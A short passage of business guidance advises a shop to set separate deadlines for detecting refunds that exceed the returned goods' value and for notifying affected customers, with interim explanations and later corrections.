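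The shop should set separate time limits for detecting a problem and for telling people about it. It might allow one day to detect a refund that exceeds the value of the returned goods, then two working days to tell the customer and anyone else affected. If the investigation isn't finished by then, the shop can explain what it knows and send a correction later.
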